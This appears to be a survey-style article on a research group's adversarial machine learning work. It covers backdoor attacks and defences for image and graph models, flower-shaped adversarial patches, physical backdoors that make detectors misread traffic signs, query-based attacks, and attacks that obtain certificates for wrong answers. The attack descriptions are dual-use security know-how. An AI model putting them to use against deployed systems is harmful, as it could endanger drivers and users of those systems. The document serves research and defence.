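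Graph neural networks, which work on data made up of items and the links between them, can have backdoors too. Adelaide University lists *Graph spectral purification for backdoor defence in graph neural networks*, a 2025 journal paper by Yang, Doan, Ranasinghe and others. Spectral methods describe a graph through the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix built from its links. Some of the same researchers presented a backdoor attack on graph networks in 2022.

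Other groups are working on the same problem. In *GDetox*, Sui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) purify a backdoored graph model through knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* that existing graph defences focus mainly on attacks triggered by a subgraph, a small group of linked items. These defences may therefore be too narrow.

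### Newer backdoors against STRIP and Februus

A defence may fail against an attack its designers did not anticipate. In *HaS-Nets*, Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020) developed backdoors that leave weaker statistical traces and tested them on four defences. The attack success rate was 99% against STRIP and 91.2% against Februus. Their attacker typically controlled less than 2% of the training data and did not know the network's design or the defence's settings.

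Ali and colleagues tested STRIP on CIFAR10 using the code its developers had released, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the failure. They add that other researchers had already shown STRIP to be vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it. A stricter threshold stopped more of the new attacks but also rejected more clean images.

Ali and colleagues tested Februus on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing that Doan and colleagues had not used. Februus found and removed the trigger of a simpler version of the attack on this data, so the failure is more likely due to the attack's new design than to the change of data. Ali and colleagues also doubt that Februus would work against a faint trigger spread over the whole image, since it would have to remove and rebuild most of the picture.

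This test was not fully independent. Nepal had co-written STRIP, though not Februus, and the paper promotes its own defence, which gave the researchers a reason to show that existing ones fail. But a co-author of STRIP had little to gain from exaggerating its weaknesses. The results are strong evidence that neither defence is enough against an attacker who plans for it. They date from 2020, so they don't show how either would perform against backdoors designed since.

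As of August 2026, Scopus listed 796 citations for STRIP, 265 for Februus, 105 for the extension to text and speech, and 1 for the graph paper. These counts measure attention and don't show that the defences work, since a paper that defeats a defence also cites it.

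## Attack experiments and Bayesian defences

Ranasinghe's group tested whether an attacker could freely choose a trigger without the risk of planting a backdoor. A backdoor lets the attacker choose any trigger, even a harmless-looking one such as a flower. Adversarial patches avoid the risk of planting a backdoor, but the early ones looked like squares of coloured noise.

### Flower patches

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021) produced flower-like patches that mislead a normally trained classifier on almost any image. They trained a generative network on 945 flower photographs from the web, then searched its output for flowers that made a particular classifier choose the class they wanted. The search required full access to the classifier but only 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs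 in 1,000 classes.

They then tried four of the patches on all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images. The patches covered 10% to 20% of the picture, usually in the lower right corner. When they moved one patch to nine different positions, its success rate stayed between 91.8% and 96.5%. The attack also worked on other kinds of images:

| Images | Attacker's goal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
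| ImageNet photographs | A chosen class | 94.1% to 95.1% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | A chosen class (car) | up to 90.1% |
| German traffic signs | Any wrong class | up to 95.8% |
| Faces of public figures | A chosen person (Barack Obama) | up to 97.3% |

A patch of this size could cause errors just by covering part of the picture. To test this, Doan and colleagues pasted 256 random flowers onto the same kinds of images. The error rate rose from 21.1% to 30.5% on 1,000 ImageNet images and from 5.3% to 6.0% on faces. These figures count any error, whereas most of the TnT tests counted only one particular wrong answer, so covering the picture explains little of the TnT effect.

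In a survey of 250 people, 90% of votes rated the flower patches natural, compared with 12% for an earlier patch attack and 0.4% for another. In a second survey, the patches scored 89.6% and photographs of real flowers scored 97.2%. But participants saw the patches by themselves, and they may look odd on a stop sign.

For the physical test, Doan and colleagues printed the patches and filmed them with an iPhone 6S, indoors and outdoors. The classifier output the attacker's class in more than 90% of frames. The attack therefore still works after printing and filming, which can blur fine details and shift colours. They do not break this figure down by distance, angle or light, so it is hard to tell under which conditions the attack stops working. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate photographs.

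An attacker without access to the target model can build a patch on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Patches built on an accurate network caused errors on other networks more than 60% of the time, but a patch built on a small, less accurate network caused errors on a stronger one only 36% of the time. Any wrong class counted as a success in these tests.

Two networks that other researchers had trained to withstand patches still classified 80.4% and 72.2% of CIFAR10 images correctly when attacked with conventional adversarial patches. With flower patches of the same size, the figures fell to 13.8% and 11.0%. Training on one kind of patch therefore gave little protection against another. Doan and colleagues suggest adding flower patches to the training data, but expect that an attacker could then switch to a different object.

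### Backdoors on real roads

An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, often from a moving vehicle. In a digital test, the researcher pastes the trigger into the image file, so its edges are clean and its colours are right. A real sticker used as a trigger looks tiny in the first frames, grows as the car approaches, and may be blurred or in shade. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) identifies a lack of robustness to such physical conditions as a weakness of earlier attacks, and uses triggers of varying size to allow for distance.

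Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, tested backdoors on traffic signs and vehicles outdoors. They recorded 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames. A phone on a car's dashboard filmed roadside signs from 10 to 60 metres away at 30 to 80 km/h. A car covers those 50 metres in two to six seconds, so a detector has only that long to identify the sign correctly. A drone carrying a GoPro filmed moving cars from 20 metres above. The triggers were Post-it notes and flower stickers on the signs, and two kinds of sticker on the cars.

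The usual digital method of planting a backdoor works on classifiers but did not produce effective attacks on detectors in these conditions. The group therefore developed MORPHING, which prepares the training data with images of physical triggers. Doan and colleagues describe it as "remarkably successful" and found that existing defences were poorly equipped to stop it. In their demonstrations, detectors misclassified stop signs and T-junction signs as 110 km/h speed limits, or failed to detect stop and give-way signs.

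Another Australian team has since questioned the comparison between the two methods. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, trained four detectors on a public traffic-sign dataset and tested them on the physical signs that Ranasinghe's group had released. They compared MORPHING with BadDet, an earlier attack that relies on digital triggers. For attacks meant to change a sign's class, BadDet did better on all four:

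| Detector | BadDet, success on physical signs | MORPHING, success on physical signs |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 79.8% | 76.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1% | 75.7% |
| DINO | 79.8% | 42.1% |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1% | 73.7% |

This contradicts the finding that digital poisoning fails outdoors, at least for this kind of attack. Dunnett and colleagues used a plain blue square as the trigger, scaled it to each sign and grouped the signs into broad categories, which may explain the difference. They were promoting their own attack, so they had a reason to show MORPHING's weaknesses, but not to make BadDet look effective, since other researchers had developed it.

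They also object to how researchers count successful attacks. A detector can output two boxes for one sign, one with the attacker's class and one with the correct class, and the usual measure counts this as a success. Faster R-CNN still output the correct class for 99% of signs under BadDet and 84% under MORPHING. The danger then depends on how the car's software resolves the conflict, which none of these tests measured.

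Making signs disappear was harder. Dunnett and colleagues adapted MORPHING to remove any type of sign, but it succeeded on 8% to 55% of physical signs, depending on the detector. Their own attack succeeded on 60% to 85%, though it requires control over the training process as well as the data.

Clothing can also be a trigger. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) reports tests in which a detector missed people near a particular T-shirt or hat. The attack had a success rate at or near 100% in most of the 19 videos. Gao and Nepal, who had worked on STRIP, co-wrote the paper. Together, the studies are evidence that physical backdoors in detectors are a credible threat, but their findings conflict on whether an attacker needs a special method to plant one.

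### Attacks through queries

An outsider who cannot inspect a commercial model can still send it queries. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe studied how effective an attack can be with a limited number of queries.

Their RamBoAttack (2022) assumes that the service returns only the predicted class. Earlier attacks used these predictions to estimate how to change the whole image, but they stopped making progress with some combinations of starting image and target class. RamBoAttack instead changes small, randomly chosen regions, and it found smaller alterations in these hard cases with the same number of queries. A model may therefore seem robust only because the attack used to test it stopped making progress.

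The sparse attacks change as few pixels as possible. SparseEvo (2022) also uses only the class the model predicts, and it needed far fewer queries than the previous best attack of its kind. BruSLeAttack (2024) uses the confidence scores that many services provide, and the researchers demonstrated it on Google Cloud Vision. Neither attack needs the model's parameters, so hiding them is weak protection. Withholding the scores would block BruSLeAttack but not SparseEvo.

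### Certificates for wrong answers

Attack experiments can show that a defence fails, but a failed attack doesn't show that the defence is safe, because a better attack may exist. Certified defences address this with a proof. Randomised smoothing, a common method for large images, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the most frequent class. It then calculates a certified radius:

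R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the noise level, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, R is about 1.16, and no change to the image smaller than this can alter the prediction. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If p is not above 0.5, the defence returns no prediction. Because p comes from random samples, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance.

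The certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If an attacker changes an image enough to leave its certified region, a wrong class may win just as clearly, and the defence will then certify that class. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) demonstrated this with large but visually subtle changes. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) did it with much smaller changes, altering only the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier. They took the idea partly from RamBoAttack, whose changes tended to concentrate in those parts.

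In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. The attack changed the image by a distance of 4, and the defence then certified the wrong class with a radius of 1.23. Both certificates are valid because the change was ten times the first radius. Two certified regions with different classes cannot overlap, so any attack that produced these radii would have to move the image by at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63.

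A distance of 4 is still a small change. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it alters each value by about 1% of its range. The guarantee covers a much smaller range of changes than a person might overlook.

Vo and colleagues tested their attack on 100 correctly classified ImageNet images for each model and noise level, with full access to the model. Against an ensemble of three networks at the lowest noise level, it succeeded almost every time, compared with about 40% for the 2020 attack. When the attacker had to obtain a certificate for one chosen class, the new attack succeeded over 80% of the time and the 2020 attack just over 20%. More noise made this much harder. In a small test of 20 images at σ = 0.5, the attack never obtained a certificate for the chosen class with changes of size 2, and succeeded 30% of the time with changes of size 10.

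The results for a chosen class are the stronger evidence. For the other attacks, the definition in the appendix counts every image that did not get a certificate for its true class, which would include abstentions by the defence. The user study also doesn't fully support the claim that the changes are imperceptible. On average, 58% to 74% of participants found the new images more natural than those from the 2020 attack, but they might still have noticed something wrong.

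Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. agree that their attacks do not invalidate the certificates, but they warn against treating a large radius as a sign that the label is correct. *Et Tu Certifications* (2024) finds that a published certificate can also help an attacker decide how far to move an image. An attack that used this information found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks. The paper recommends keeping certificates confidential.

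### Averaging over many models

Bayesian neural networks are the group's main constructive answer to adversarial examples. To classify an input, such a network averages the predictions of n parameter sets, θ₁ to θₙ, all of which fit the training data D reasonably well:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ p(y | x, θᵢ)

Suppose three parameter sets assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90 to the correct label for an image of a stop sign. An attacker alters the image, and the probabilities fall to 0.10, 0.80 and 0.75. The average is 0.55, so the prediction is still correct, and the disagreement among the sets is a warning. If the three sets were almost identical, they would all have failed.

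Adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered examples as well as clean ones, can make the parameter sets of a Bayesian network collapse into near copies. In a paper for the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Doan, Abbasnejad, Javen Qinfeng Shi and Ranasinghe countered this by pushing the sets apart during training. They also trained the network to have similar information gain from the clean and altered versions of a picture, because an attacker's alterations add nothing useful to it. Information gain measures how much an example would teach the network about its parameters.

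They proved that this limits the damage an attack can do on average. In simplified form, the result is

|R_adv − R| ≤ B(ΔI)

where R is the average loss on clean training examples, R_adv is the average loss on their altered versions, and ΔI is the difference in information gain. The bound B shrinks as ΔI does. It assumes that attacks stay within a fixed size and that training really does make ΔI small, which is difficult to verify for attacks not used in training. It also limits only the gap between the two losses, so a model that is bad on both could satisfy it. Unlike a certificate, it gives no guarantee for any individual image.

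In experiments on CIFAR10 and STL-10, two sets of small photographs, the method improved robustness by up to 20% over ordinary adversarial training and an earlier Bayesian method. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.035 of its range, or about 9 of 255 brightness levels.

Independent researchers have challenged the idea that Bayesian neural networks are naturally robust. *Attacking Bayes* (2024) reports that fairly simple attacks defeated both networks trained with the best available Bayesian methods and attempts to detect adversarial examples from a network's uncertainty. This doesn't refute the ICML paper, which combined Bayesian learning with adversarial training, but it suggests that averaging predictions alone provides little protection against an attacker who targets the averaged prediction.

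### Detecting altered malware

Malware writers can alter a program so that a detector classifies it as harmless, but the altered program still has to run. This slows adversarial training, which needs many working examples of altered malware. In a 2023 paper, Doan, Ranasinghe and colleagues instead altered the numerical features that the detector extracts from each program. They proved that every working alteration of a program corresponds to a feature change that their method considers, so a detector that withstood all of those changes would also withstand the altered programs. However, training can only sample the possible changes, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the trained detector is immune.

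On a dataset of more than 20 million Windows programs, the Bayesian detectors with adversarial training were up to 15% more robust than the alternatives against stronger attacks. A 2024 paper from the group left out the adversarial training and used disagreement between parameter sets to flag suspicious programs. This method generally worked on Android, Windows and PDF malware, and worked better when the parameter sets were more varied. The failures in *Attacking Bayes* included the same kind of detection, although on images. An attacker who knows about the check can try to make the parameter sets agree on the wrong answer.

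### Bella: cheaper Bayesian training

Storing and training many complete parameter sets is impractical for large models. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024), which Doan and Ranasinghe co-wrote and presented at a 2025 conference, describes a cheaper method. It keeps one pretrained set of weights, θ₀, fixed and learns a small correction for each member of the ensemble:

θᵢ = θ₀ + BᵢAᵢ

Bᵢ is a tall, narrow matrix and Aᵢ a short, wide one, so together they contain far fewer values than θ₀. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million values. At rank 4, Bᵢ has four columns and Aᵢ has four rows, so each correction has only 32,768 values. Five complete copies would require training about 84 million values, compared with about 164,000 for five corrections.

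The researchers tested Bella on tasks including ImageNet, tissue slides from different hospitals and questions about images. It matched and sometimes outperformed conventional Bayesian methods. The researchers acknowledge that small corrections to one model may not capture the full variety of possible parameter sets, but argue that much of this variety may consist of networks that behave identically.

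*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), which presents a competing method, points out two remaining drawbacks. Bella needs a separate pass through the network for each ensemble member, so five members take five passes at each training step. It also depends on a good pretrained model, which may not exist for a new type of network. Since every member shares that model's weights, a backdoor already in those weights could affect the whole ensemble.
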